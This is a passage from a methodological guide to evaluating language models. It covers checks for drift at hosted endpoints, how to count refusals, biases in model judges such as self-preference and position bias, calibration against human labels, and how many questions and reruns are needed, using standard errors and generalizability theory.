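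Over 23 days, the study detected lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints, including the Mistral redirection. The endpoints were mostly cheap ones, so 8 in 53 isn't an estimate for the whole market. Hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. Where a host returns token probabilities, the earlier method from Chauvin and colleagues tracks those instead and can detect a single step of further training. But many hosts don't return them, and users can't set the temperature to 0 on the newest closed models. For those models, the team has to compare ordinary answers from different dates.

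### A procedure for the matrix

The team should first pin the model by requesting the most specific name available instead of an alias. If it uses a gateway, it should also name one host and switch off fallbacks to others. The log should show the model and host that actually answered, along with any revision code or "system fingerprint" in the response. Pape and colleagues also recommend reporting the date and all settings, and describing results as time-dependent if the evaluator can't fix the model revision or the route.

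Next, the team compares each third-party host with a reference. The developer's own endpoint is usually the best choice, though it isn't neutral. Mei and colleagues found that one model's developer applies a penalty of about 1.5 to repeated tokens on its own service. Developers' endpoints also often have weaker data security, according to Epoch AI, which matters if the questions are private. With an open-weight model, the team can also use its own copy as the reference, if it sets the model up correctly.

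Then it chooses a fixed set of cells to rerun at the start, middle and end of the matrix. Asking ten questions ten times under each of two conditions (no persona and nurse) gives 200 answers per model, which is close to the sample size in Gao and colleagues' simulations. Checking three models three times takes 1,800 answers and costs about $25 at the invented prices used earlier. The most useful questions are those on which the pilot runs disagreed, because their answers change most easily.

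If a model gives a particular answer about half the time, the difference between two checks of 200 answers each has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A 3-point change in how often the model recommends seeing a doctor could therefore easily be due to chance, but a 15-point change needs an explanation. Comparing the texts of the answers with Model Equality Testing may reveal smaller changes.

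The harness runs every cell once per pass, so the team can put the checks before the first pass, after the third and after the fifth. If Model B changes between the last two checks, the simplest remedy is to discard its fourth and fifth passes, which leaves three runs of each of its cells. The team should set this rule before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to discard only the inconvenient passes.

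The alternative is to keep all the data and add a term for "before or after the change" to the statistical model. In another invented case, Model B's rate with no persona falls from 60% in the first three passes to 52% in the last two, and its rate with the nurse persona falls from 20% to 12%. The five-pass averages are 56.8% and 16.8%, so the nurse persona still lowers the rate by 40 points. Model A stays at 80% with no persona, so its average lead over Model B is 23.2 points, up from 20 before the change. Drift cancels out of the persona effect here only because every pass included both conditions and both rates fell by the same amount. If the nurse effect itself had changed, the team would have to report the two periods separately.

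### What nobody outside can check for a closed model

A closed model has no public weights to compare against, but the team can test whether a cloud company or reseller returns the same kind of answers as the developer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed significantly from OpenAI's on both mathematics and science questions. The study warns that passing wouldn't have certified a reseller as faithful, because the test covers only the answers sampled.

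For the developer's own endpoint, the team can only compare results from different dates. It can't see the numerical precision, any hidden instructions, or whether a smaller model handles some of the requests. If any of these was in place from the first day, the comparison would not reveal it. A host could also recognise well-known test prompts and treat them better than ordinary traffic.

A developer's assurance that a model hasn't changed doesn't rule out faults in how it is served. In 2024, Anthropic's Jason Clinton, quoted by Willison, answered complaints about Claude 3 by saying that its model file never changes after launch and that every server runs the same software. The next year, infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them. At the peak, they affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. An evaluator who ran a matrix during those weeks would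 have recorded the degraded answers as Claude's.

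## Scoring answers from different models fairly

A scoring rule can be the same for every model and still favour one of them. If the invented team searches the answers for the word "doctor", it will find Model A's "see your doctor" and miss Model B's "book an appointment with your GP". A language model judge would recognise both, but it might give higher scores to answers written in its own style. The team also has to decide how to count replies that don't answer the question.

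### Refusals and the denominator

Suppose Model A refuses 40% of the questions and advises seeing a doctor in half of the rest, while Model B never refuses and gives that advice in 40% of its answers (invented figures). Model A gives the advice on 30% of all questions, which is lower than Model B's rate, but on 50% of the questions it answers, which is higher.

The rate over all questions is right for a team that wants to know what users receive. To study the advice itself, such as how cautious a model is when it answers, the team should use the rate over answers given. But this second rate compares the models on different questions, and Model A may refuse the most alarming ones. If Model B recommends a doctor for 70% of the questions Model A refuses, it must recommend one for only 20% of the others, because its overall rate is 40% (0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 40). On the questions both models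 answered, Model A then recommends a doctor 50% of the time and Model B 20%. The team should publish this comparison too, along with each model's refusal rate.

Refusals can also distort persona effects. If "I am a nurse" stops Model A from refusing, the share of all questions on which it advises a doctor rises from 30% to 50%, even though the share among the questions it answers stays at half.

Many refusals are also referrals, as in "I can't advise on this, so please speak to a doctor." The team should therefore record both whether each reply answers the question and whether it advises seeing a doctor. If half of Model A's refusals contain a referral, 50% of all its replies advise seeing a doctor.

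Blank or garbled replies should be counted separately from the timeouts and failed calls that the harness logs. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of language proficiency, scores an empty reply as wrong. That makes sense when every question has a right answer, but not in the running example.

### Fixed rules, human raters and model judges

A fixed rule, such as a keyword search, takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same text. It works best when the prompt allows only a few possible answers. In one M-GATE task, the model must say whether a sentence contains an error, using a single word, yes or no. A short program reads the reply. When it can't, which happens in fewer than 2% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 classifies the reply as yes or no without knowing which model wrote it. Burkert and colleagues checked about 50 of these cases per language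 and found no mistakes.

Free-text health advice is harder to score, because a keyword search for "see a doctor" also matches "you don't need to see a doctor". A person can score these answers correctly, but even at one minute each (an invented figure), the team's 6,000 answers would take 100 hours.

How well human raters agree depends heavily on what they are judging. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had two people rate AI-written explanations of small neural networks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Kappa was 0.96 for whether an explanation had identified the network's task, a yes-or-no question, but only 0.37 for how well a proposed experiment would test a hypothesis. Similarly, raters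 will probably agree more on whether an answer advises seeing a doctor than on whether its advice is good.

Model judges are fast and can be more consistent than people. On 300 translations, the three judges in M-GATE agreed with one another more closely than three professional linguists did. But judges can agree because they make the same mistake, and their explanations are a poor check on their verdicts. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and found that judges could give reasons that fitted their verdicts even when they disagreed with human preferences.

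Judges also produce invalid output. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro always gave a usable verdict, but the small model Phi-4-mini did so only 62.7% of the time. Mikhailov and colleagues count a missing verdict as a judge error and report each judge's rate of valid verdicts. In a matrix, the team should report this rate separately for each model being judged, because a judge that fails on long answers will leave more gaps for models that write longer ones.

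### A lenient judge and a partial judge

Some judges are stricter than others. That does little harm if a judge is equally strict with every model, because the gaps between models stay the same. Four other faults can change the gaps:

| Fault | What the judge favours | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | Its own answers | Compare its score for its own answer with other judges' scores for that answer |
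| Family preference | Answers from related models | Make the same comparison for answers by its relatives |
| Position bias | The answer in a certain place, often the first | Swap the order and count how often the winner changes |
| Length bias | Longer answers | Check whether it prefers the longer answer more often than human raters do |

The first two are easy to confuse with leniency. In this invented example, three judges decide how often each model advises seeing a doctor:

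| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model A's lead over the average of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 (related to Model A) | 88% | 60% | 50% | 33 points |
| Judge 2 (unrelated) | 90% | 70% | 60% | 25 points |
| Judge 3 (unrelated) | 80% | 60% | 50% | 25 points |

Judge 2 is lenient. It gives every model a rate 10 points higher than Judge 3 does, possibly because it counts vague remarks such as "get help if it worsens". Judge 1 is biased towards Model A, which is related to it. It agrees with Judge 3 on Models B and C but gives Model A 8 points more, though still less than Judge 2 does. Judge 1's row alone would suggest a bias of 33 points, but 25 of those points also appear in the unrelated judges' rows.

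*K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific requests, uses the 33 − 25 = 8 calculation to measure self-preference. It takes the gap between the scores a judge gives itself and those it gives everyone else, then subtracts the gap between the same models in the other judges' scores. *CompanionBench* (2026), which scores emotional companionship, adds a precaution by using only models unrelated to any judge as its baseline, because another judge's favouritism could otherwise distort the comparison. With this method, GPT-5.1 favoured OpenAI's models by 0.21 points in English and 0.28 in Chinese.

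Without such a correction, the results can be misleading. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the raw gap between a judge's scores for itself and for others ranged from +1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for a small Qwen model. The study reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared once it controlled for other differences.

A common remedy is to leave out a judge when scoring its own relatives, as *Re-Search* (2026) does in one of its checks, but this can introduce a new error. In the table, removing Judge 1 for Model A alone gives Model A an average of 85%, while Model B keeps its three-judge average of 63.3%. The lead is 21.7 points, still above the 20-point lead in both unrelated judges' scores, because lenient Judge 2 now has more weight in Model A's average than in Model B's. Removing Judge 1 for every model gives 85% against 65%, the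 correct 20-point lead.

### The crossed-panel study

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured family preference with four families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. One judge from each family compared the answers of every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). No judge compared its own answers, because a different model from its family had written them.

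Each comparison shared one point between the two answers, or half a point each if the two orders produced different winners. The study then held the answers' family fixed and changed the judge:

lift for family f = (average score from f's own judge) − (average score from the other three judges)

Every family had a positive lift, from 3.4 points out of 100 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing scores along a judge's row would have made the Qwen judge seem biased by 16 points and the Yi judge seem unbiased, although both had a lift of 7.6 points. They would have seemed different only because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

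The other three judges might have been wrong about quality, so Awuni and colleagues also had two researchers judge 400 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written what. The researchers agreed on 266 pairs, and 248 of these could be matched to the judges' results. In a regression on this subset, the family coefficient was 0.370 on the log-odds scale, which would raise an expected score of 0.50 to about 0.59. If the favoured answers were really better, adding the human label to the regression should have shrunk the coefficient, but it rose slightly, to 0.382. With two raters who disagreed on a third of the pairs, this check could miss smaller quality differences.

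Judges may prefer text from related models partly because it is familiar. Such text was more predictable to them, and controlling for predictability in the full data reduced the coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116. This doesn't establish that familiarity causes the preference, since something else could make a text both predictable and good.

Position bias was a bigger problem. The winner changed in 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places, which is too often for ordinary indecision to explain. A judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, regardless of order, will pick different winners in the two orders with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Gemma's judge changed its pick in 78.8% of pairs, as it would if it chose the first answer 88% of the time regardless of content. A rate below 50%, like Qwen's 42.1%, doesn't rule out position bias, because a milder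 bias could also produce it.

Judging each pair in both orders and splitting the point when the verdict reverses removes pure position bias, but it also erases any real preference in the reversed pairs, because they all become ties. The invented team avoids this problem by having the judge read one answer at a time.

Using a panel in which one judge was related to one of the candidates, instead of the balanced panel of four, changed 18.5% of the outcomes. These judges were weak, though, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current large models. On the pairs where the two human raters agreed, the panel matched them only 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common label.

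### Self-preference in medical answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested newer models on a subject close to the running example. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions that physicians had asked in practice. Each of the eight then ranked all eight answers to every question, without names and in random order. The main measure was

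rank bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the answer's own author)

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 ranks. The gap ranged from 0.32 ranks for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Other measures would have ordered the judges differently. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher, because it scored strictly overall but less strictly on its own answers. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, mostly because the other judges also rated its answers highest. They already placed it about second on average, so its rank bias of 0.97 was almost as large as it could be. This limit makes the sizes of the biases hard to compare between strong and weak models.

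Revealing the authors' names reduced the average bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on a subset of 200 questions. The judges therefore seem to respond to something in the answers, perhaps their style or formatting. Removing the scoring criteria and asking only for a ranking didn't help.

Separately, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places, after accounting for the judge, the question and the author. Longer answers may contain more useful detail, so this alone doesn't prove a length bias. PRIMEAPE's comparison with human choices is better evidence, since 10 of the 12 judges chose the longer answer more often than people did.

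Until Ansari and colleagues finish their physician review, we can't tell whether models score their own answers too high or the other judges score them too low.

### Why some studies find almost nothing

M-GATE found a much smaller effect. In its translation task, models translate an English sentence into another language and back, and three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score how much of the meaning survived. On a five-point scale, the judges gave models from their own company 0.18 to 0.36 points more than other models. When Burkert and colleagues compared each score with the other two judges' scores for the same translation, the overall advantage was only 0.025 points.

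Even that estimate may be too high. The separate lifts were 0.027 for Google's judge, 0.007 for Anthropic's and −0.001 for OpenAI's, which average about 0.01. OpenAI's judge gave generous scores to all models, and OpenAI had the most entries in the benchmark, so pooling the data probably made some of that generosity look like favouritism. The method also can't detect a bias that all three judges share. To check for one, Burkert and colleagues rely on the linguists, whose average scores correlated at 0.78 with the panel's.

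Khan and colleagues found no consistent advantage for a judge's own family. They scored explanations written by four models, using GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. These are the scores for the two models that were also judges, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Measure | Judge | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of descriptions | GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.60 | −0.12 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.58 | 0.67 | −0.09 |
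| Task identified correctly | GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.85 | −0.12 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.23 |

On descriptions, the Gemini judge is simply more lenient, and the lead differs slightly between judges in the opposite direction from what self-preference would produce. On task identification, GPT trails Gemini by 12 points with the GPT judge and 23 with the Gemini judge. The 11-point difference could come from favouritism by either judge or both, and two judges aren't enough to tell. Both judges put Gemini first, so the conclusion about the models holds.

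The studies may differ because their judges did different tasks. The judges in M-GATE and in Khan and colleagues' study compared a text with a reference that stated the right meaning or answer. Those in the two studies with larger effects decided which open-ended answer was better. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026) fits this pattern. Its judges checked answers against known ones, and switching from a GPT judge to a Claude judge left the order of five systems unchanged. In PRIMEAPE, self-preference was strongest for the broad criteria of overall quality and naturalness. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) is an exception. Its judges rated a dental hygiene coach on qualities such as relevance and safety and showed no clear family preference. The studies also used different judges, so the task is only a likely explanation. It is still a good reason to ask a judge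 something specific, such as whether an answer advises seeing a doctor, rather than how good the answer is.

### Whether the judge should see the persona

The harness should remove the persona sentence from the question before passing it to the judge, because the judge can decide whether an answer advises seeing a doctor without it. With the persona included, the judge may classify "discuss it with the team" as ordinary talk between colleagues when the user is a nurse, but as a referral when the user is a gardener. The measured persona effect would then include the judge's bias about nurses.

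To assess whether advice suits the person asking, the judge has to see the persona. It should get the same description for every model, and the scoring instructions should specify what suitable advice for that person contains.

An answer can reveal the persona even when the persona sentence is hidden from the judge. An opening such as "As a nurse, you'll know" reveals the persona directly, and an assigned persona can change the tone of every line. A judge scoring clarity might give a gruff character a lower score than a polite one for the same advice. Automatically removing phrases that reveal the persona is risky because it may also remove part of the advice.

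The team can measure these leaks by changing what the judge sees while keeping the advice the same. To test the effect of the label, it shows the judge the same answers twice, first saying the user is a nurse and then saying the user is a gardener. If the judge finds a referral in 46% of them under the first label and 52% under the second (invented figures), up to 6 percentage points of a nurse effect could come from the judge. To test the effect of style, someone rewrites 50 answers in a neutral tone, and the judge scores both versions.

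### Building and calibrating a panel

Blinding takes little effort, so the team should remove model names, including any that appear in the answers. But the medical results suggest that this won't remove self-preference.

The safest judges come from developers with no model in the matrix. *K-Bench* shows the risk of using contestants as judges. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked Luna, a model from the same family, second of nine, while the other two judges ranked it fourth. *K-Bench* recommends either excluding contestants from judging or adding enough neutral judges to outvote them. Using one judge from every developer in the matrix is fairer than using a single contestant, but the biases won't cancel if one judge favours itself by 0.3 ranks and another by 2.9.

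A bigger panel of judges isn't necessarily more accurate. In PRIMEAPE, the best single judge scored 49.4 on a measure of agreement with people, which gives rare and common verdicts equal weight. A majority vote of the top five judges scored 48.9, and a vote of all twelve scored 45.7. The main advantage of using several judges is that it reveals where they disagree.

The way a panel combines its judges' verdicts also affects the result. Khan and colleagues keep the lower of two scores, so that neither judge can inflate a result alone. For a yes-or-no outcome, this means both judges must say yes. If each judge independently misses 10% of real referrals, the pair misses 19%, while a majority vote of three judges misses about 3%. A majority vote is therefore better for estimating how often a model refers users to a doctor.

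The team needs human labels to find errors that all the judges share. It could draw 100 answers at random from each model, 25 from each of the four persona conditions, and have two people label them without seeing the model, the persona or the judges' verdicts. It should settle disagreements between the two labellers before comparing the labels with the panel's verdicts.

The comparison has to be separate for each model. Suppose Models A and B both truly advise a doctor in 60% of answers, but Model A does so bluntly and Model B in hints. The panel catches 98% of Model A's referrals and 80% of Model B's, and wrongly sees a referral in 5% of the other answers from each (invented figures). It will report 60.8% for Model A and 50% for Model B, a gap of almost 11 points between two equally cautious models. The correction is

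true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For Model B, that gives (0.50 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.60. Using one detection rate for all the models would leave much of the gap.

With 100 labels per model, the correction is rough. If 60 of Model B's 100 labelled answers contain a referral, the panel's 80% detection rate for that model has a standard error of about 5 points. It is often better to use the labels to find out why the panel misses Model B's hints, rewrite the scoring instructions and rescore every model's saved answers. The team then needs fresh human labels to check the new instructions, because it wrote them to fit the old labels.

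## Deciding how many prompts and runs are needed

Each of the 12 rates in the invented team's table is an average of 500 answers, but those answers come from only 100 questions. Runs of the same question tend to agree, so they add less information than new questions would. The size of this gap depends on how much answers vary between questions and how much they vary between runs of the same question. Once the team has estimated both, it can work out the error in any comparison and decide whether to add more questions or more runs.

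### The parts of a score

Suppose an answer scores 1 if it advises seeing a doctor and 0 if it doesn't. Each score is then a sum of nine parts:

score = μ + M + P + Q + MP + MQ + PQ + MPQ + e

| Term | What it measures in the running example |
|---|---|
| μ | The average over all models, personas and questions |
| M | How far a model's average is from μ |
| P | How far a persona's average is from μ |
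| Q | How far a question's average is from μ (high for chest pain, low for a paper cut) |
| MP | How far a persona's effect differs from model to model |
| MQ | One model's unusual caution, or lack of it, on a particular question |
| PQ | A persona's extra effect on some questions, such as the nurse's on drug doses |
| MPQ | An extra persona effect on some questions in one model only |
| e | Rerun noise |

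The team wants conclusions about the specific models and personas it chose, so statisticians would call these factors fixed. The questions are a sample, because another 100 health questions would have served just as well and the team wants its conclusions to hold for those too. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) similarly treats questions and prompt wordings as sampled and models and temperatures as fixed.

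Which parts of a comparison count as samples depends on the claim. A team writing about language models in general would have to treat its three models as a very small sample. If the claim is about how models treat nurses, however they mention their job, the sentence "I am a nurse" is a sample of one wording.

Even the questions can be treated as fixed if only those questions matter. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls performance on the questions in a test "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider set of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

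### The standard error of a rate

A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, and an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate will contain the true value about 95% of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how it depends on the two kinds of variation. For n questions with K runs each,

standard error of a rate = √((B + W/K) / n)

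where B is the variance between questions (how much their true rates differ) and W is the average variance within a question (how much its runs differ).

Suppose B is 0.15 and W is 0.10 (invented, like all the figures in the running example). Their sum is 0.25, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome that is "yes" half the time. With 100 questions and 5 runs, the standard error is √((0.15 + 0.02) / 100) = 0.041, or about 4 percentage points. Someone who treated the 500 answers as independent would calculate √(0.25 / 500) = 0.022 and report an interval only about half as wide as it should be. That smaller standard error would be correct for 500 different questions with one run each.

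If the team cared only about its own 100 questions, the variance between them would no longer count as error, and the standard error would be √(0.02 / 100) = 0.014.

At the other extreme, the team could ask one question 500 times. The standard error of the rate for that question would be √(0.10 / 500) = 0.014. As an estimate of the rate for health questions in general, the same result would have a standard error of 0.39, because the rate depends on whether the team picked a question about, say, chest pain or a paper cut. More runs of the same question can't reduce that error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) similarly points out that when evaluators rerun a whole test several times, the spread of the totals includes only rerun noise, because every rerun uses the same questions.

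Questions can also come in groups, which statisticians call clusters. Miller found that allowing for clusters made the standard error about three times as large in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. In MGSM, which translates 250 mathematics problems into several languages, it became almost twice as large. If the invented team wrote ten questions about each of ten symptoms, its sample might really be ten symptoms rather than 100 questions. Ten paraphrases of one question would be even more alike. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore keeps all the paraphrases of a question together when it estimates error.

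Some models still let users lower the temperature, but Miller advises against doing this to remove rerun noise. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of scoring a point varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 1, the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature 0, the model always scores on questions where its chance was above a half and never scores where it was below, so the variance between questions triples to 1/4. This removes the rerun noise, but the team can no longer reduce the remaining error by averaging over runs.

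### Comparing personas on the same questions

The team can measure a persona effect more precisely than a rate, because each model gets the same questions with and without the persona. Chest pain raises the rate in both conditions, so its effect cancels when the team subtracts one from the other. In the sum above, Q and MQ disappear, leaving only the variation in the persona's effect from question to question (PQ and MPQ) and the rerun noise of both conditions:

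standard error of a persona effect = √((D + W₁/K + W₂/K) / n)

Here D is the variance of the true persona effect across questions, and W₁ and W₂ are the within-question variances of the two conditions. If D is 0.04 and both conditions have a W of 0.10, the standard error is √((0.04 + 0.02 + 0.02) / 100) = 0.028. If the team had asked different questions in the nurse condition, the standard error would have been 0.058.

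The same variances give the standard errors of other designs:

| Questions × runs | Answers per condition | Standard error of a rate | Standard error of a persona effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 100 | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| 100 × 5 | 500 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| 100 × 50 | 5,000 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| 200 × 5 | 1,000 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| 500 × 1 | 500 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

Increasing the number of runs tenfold lowers the standard error of the persona effect from 0.028 to 0.021. Doubling the number of questions lowers it to 0.020 and requires a fifth as many answers as the tenfold increase in runs. With 100 questions, the standard error cannot fall below √(0.04 / 100) = 0.020, however many runs are added.

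The first few runs are still worth having. Going from one run to five cuts the error in the persona effect by over 40%, but the error in the rate by less than 20%. Pairing removes most of the variation between questions from the persona effect, so rerun noise makes up a larger share of the remaining error.

This probably explains why published advice on reruns seems to conflict. Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that rerun noise usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing or averaging, and by only 2 to 4 points with both. Messing instead estimated a single average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Running each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the same budget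 for more questions first and then for more prompt wordings.

### Is a 10-point effect larger than a 6-point effect?

Suppose the nurse persona lowers the rate of advising a doctor by 10 points in Model A and 6 points in Model C. Each effect has a standard error of 2.8 points, so both are distinguishable from zero. The difference between them is 4 points. If the two errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of √(2.8² + 2.8²) = 4.0 points and a 95% interval from about −4 to 12 points. The team therefore can't tell whether the persona affects the two models differently (an interaction).

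The errors may not be independent, because both models answered the same questions. It's better to calculate the difference between the two models' persona effects on each question, then take the standard error of the mean of those 100 differences. If the nurse persona matters more on some questions in both models, that shared variation cancels. In the best case, only rerun noise remains and the standard error falls to 2.8 points. Even then, the 4-point difference would be only 1.4 standard errors from zero.

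Testing each model separately makes it easy to miss this. If Model C's effect had been 5 points, it would not have been significant. A table that marks significant results with asterisks would then show a nurse effect in Model A but not in Model C, even though the two effects would differ by only 1.25 standard errors.

Interactions generally need more data than main effects, as Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. In a balanced two-by-two design, the interaction has twice the standard error of the main effect. In the example, the average nurse effect over the two models is 8 points with a standard error of 2, while the interaction is 4 points with a standard error of 4. The interaction here is also half the size of the main effect, which is Gelman's default assumption. Its ratio of effect to error is therefore a quarter of the main effect's,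 and matching that ratio would take 4² = 16 times the sample.

The factor depends on that assumption. If a persona moves one model by 40 points and doesn't move the other, the interaction is twice the main effect and needs no more data than the main effect. The 30-point interaction in the earlier two-by-two table would also be easy to establish, because it would be 7.5 standard errors from zero with the variances used here.

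Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ, which for a persona effect becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D + W₁/K + W₂/K) / δ²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 sets the power (the chance of detecting a real effect) at 80%. With 100 questions and five runs, the team can detect a persona effect of about 8 points or more at that power. For the interaction, the bracket contains the variances of both models' persona effects, so its value doubles to 0.16 if the errors are independent. Detecting a true interaction of 4 points would then take about 785 questions with five runs, or about 390 with unlimited runs.

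With only 100 questions, the power to detect this interaction is about 17%. A significant result would also overstate the effect, because the estimate must be at least 7.8 points to reach significance, nearly twice the true value.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, extends this reasoning to designs that vary several things at once. It first estimates how much variance comes from each source, then uses those estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be.

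Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, teaches the method with an example about model judges. Three models score 120 learners' written requests for politeness and tact, using four wordings of the scoring instructions and five runs, which makes 7,200 scores. All the data are simulated, so the numbers illustrate the method and don't describe any real model. The aim is to tell good requests from bad ones, so the variance between requests is the signal:

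G = S / (S + RQ/q + RM/m + RQM/(q × m) + E/(q × m × r))

G is the reliability, from 0 to 1, of a score averaged over q wordings, m models and r runs. S is the variance between requests (1.089). RQ is how much the requests' relative scores change with the wording (0.052), RM is how much they change with the model (0.154), and RQM is the change specific to one pairing of wording and model (0.072). E is rerun noise (0.108). With one wording, one model and one run, G = 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 0.74.

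| Wordings × models × runs | Scores per request | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

Running one judge five times barely helps, because a judge that scores a request oddly does so on every run. In the same data, agreement between reruns of a single set-up had a median of 0.93, which most readers would take as excellent reliability. If the three models are the only judges of interest, Kishore treats them as fixed, and G for the last design rises to 0.98.

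Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, applies the theory to real answers, counting the brands that models name when someone asks for recommendations. Here the signal is the variance between cells, each a combination of model and question, and the only error is rerun noise:

G = cell variance / (cell variance + rerun variance / runs)

For 250 different questions put to three models, the cell variance was 0.414 and the rerun variance was 0.080, so G at five runs was 0.96. For five versions of one question about gifts, put to Gemini, the cell variance was 0.006 and the rerun variance was 0.082, so G at five runs was only 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.52. The reruns were about equally noisy in both sets. G was lower for the gift question because its five versions hardly differed from one another.

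No single number of runs can suit both cases. Żatuchin's first version did recommend fixed numbers, such as 10 to 12 for a confirmatory study, but it had calculated them from synthetic data that replaced the real data in the analysis code. The corrected version withdraws them and recommends a pilot instead. To reach a G of 0.80, the number of runs should be

runs = 4 × rerun variance / cell variance

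This gives one run for the 250 questions and 56 for the five gift questions. The estimate of 56 has a lower bound of 19 and no upper bound, so five questions are too few to determine how many runs are needed.

Żatuchin heads a company that sells a product using the protocol, and all the brand data come from Żatuchin's earlier studies. The best evidence for the method is therefore a test on three datasets from other teams, where projected reliability matched observed reliability in 37 of 39 cases and partly matched it in the other two. In one of those datasets, ChatGPT answered 62 political questions 100 times under each of five persona conditions, and estimates from the first ten rounds predicted the reliability of 50-round averages to within 0.04.

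A high G doesn't mean that a model's average rate is precise. In the running example, the between-question variance of 0.15 is error when the team estimates a rate for health questions in general, but signal when it compares questions to find which prompt the most referrals. With five runs, G for that comparison is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.02) = 0.88. If the team wanted to learn which questions the nurse persona affects most, the signal would be 0.04 and the rerun noise 0.20/5 = 0.04, so G would be only 0.5. Reaching 0.80 would take 20 runs. Five runs are enough to estimate the average nurse effect, but if the team used them to list the ten questions with the largest nurse effects, half the variance in the estimates it ranked would be rerun noise.

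### How noise varies with the model, persona and wording

So far the example has used one value of W for every model and persona. Real values will differ, partly because the variance of a yes-or-no score depends on the rate. It is at most 0.25 when the rate is 50% and at most 0.09 when the rate is 90%, so a persona that moves a model towards "always" or "never" also makes its scores less noisy.

Models differ in other ways too. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, gave personality questionnaires to a range of models, mostly at temperature 0, in 250 different question orders. They measured how much each answer varied on a five-point scale:

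- Larger models varied less, but the standard deviation still exceeded 0.3 in models with over 400 billion parameters.
- Models varied more when playing a person with schizophrenia than as the standard assistant, and less when playing a Buddhist monk.
- Reasoning increased the variation.
- Including the earlier questions and answers in the prompt made models under 50 billion parameters less consistent and larger ones more consistent.

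Only four of the models in that last comparison were large. Most of this variation comes from changing the order of the questions, not from rerunning the same prompt, so it shouldn't go into the formulas above as W. It is still a good reason to estimate noise separately for each model and persona.

An exploratory project in 2026 reworded tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in 26 ways and gave them to 14 models. In the sycophancy test, rewording moved almost every model's score by more than rerunning the original prompt did. The pattern was weaker in the other two tests, and most rewordings did not move scores in a consistent direction across models. Each test used only two or three original prompts, and each rewording had four runs. A rate based on four yes-or-no answers can have a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the project shows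 that wording can matter but gives little idea of how much.

If the whole matrix uses one wording of the persona sentence, extra questions don't reduce the error that comes from that wording. Suppose the nurse effect varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points. For a claim about nurses in general, the standard error is then √(2.8² + 3²) = 4.1 points, and no number of extra questions can bring it below 3. With five wordings, it falls to √(2.8² + 3²/5) = 3.1 points. The team could use a different wording for each of the five answers in a cell, without collecting more answers. Those answers would no longer be reruns of an identical prompt, so the team would need a few true reruns to measure rerun noise.

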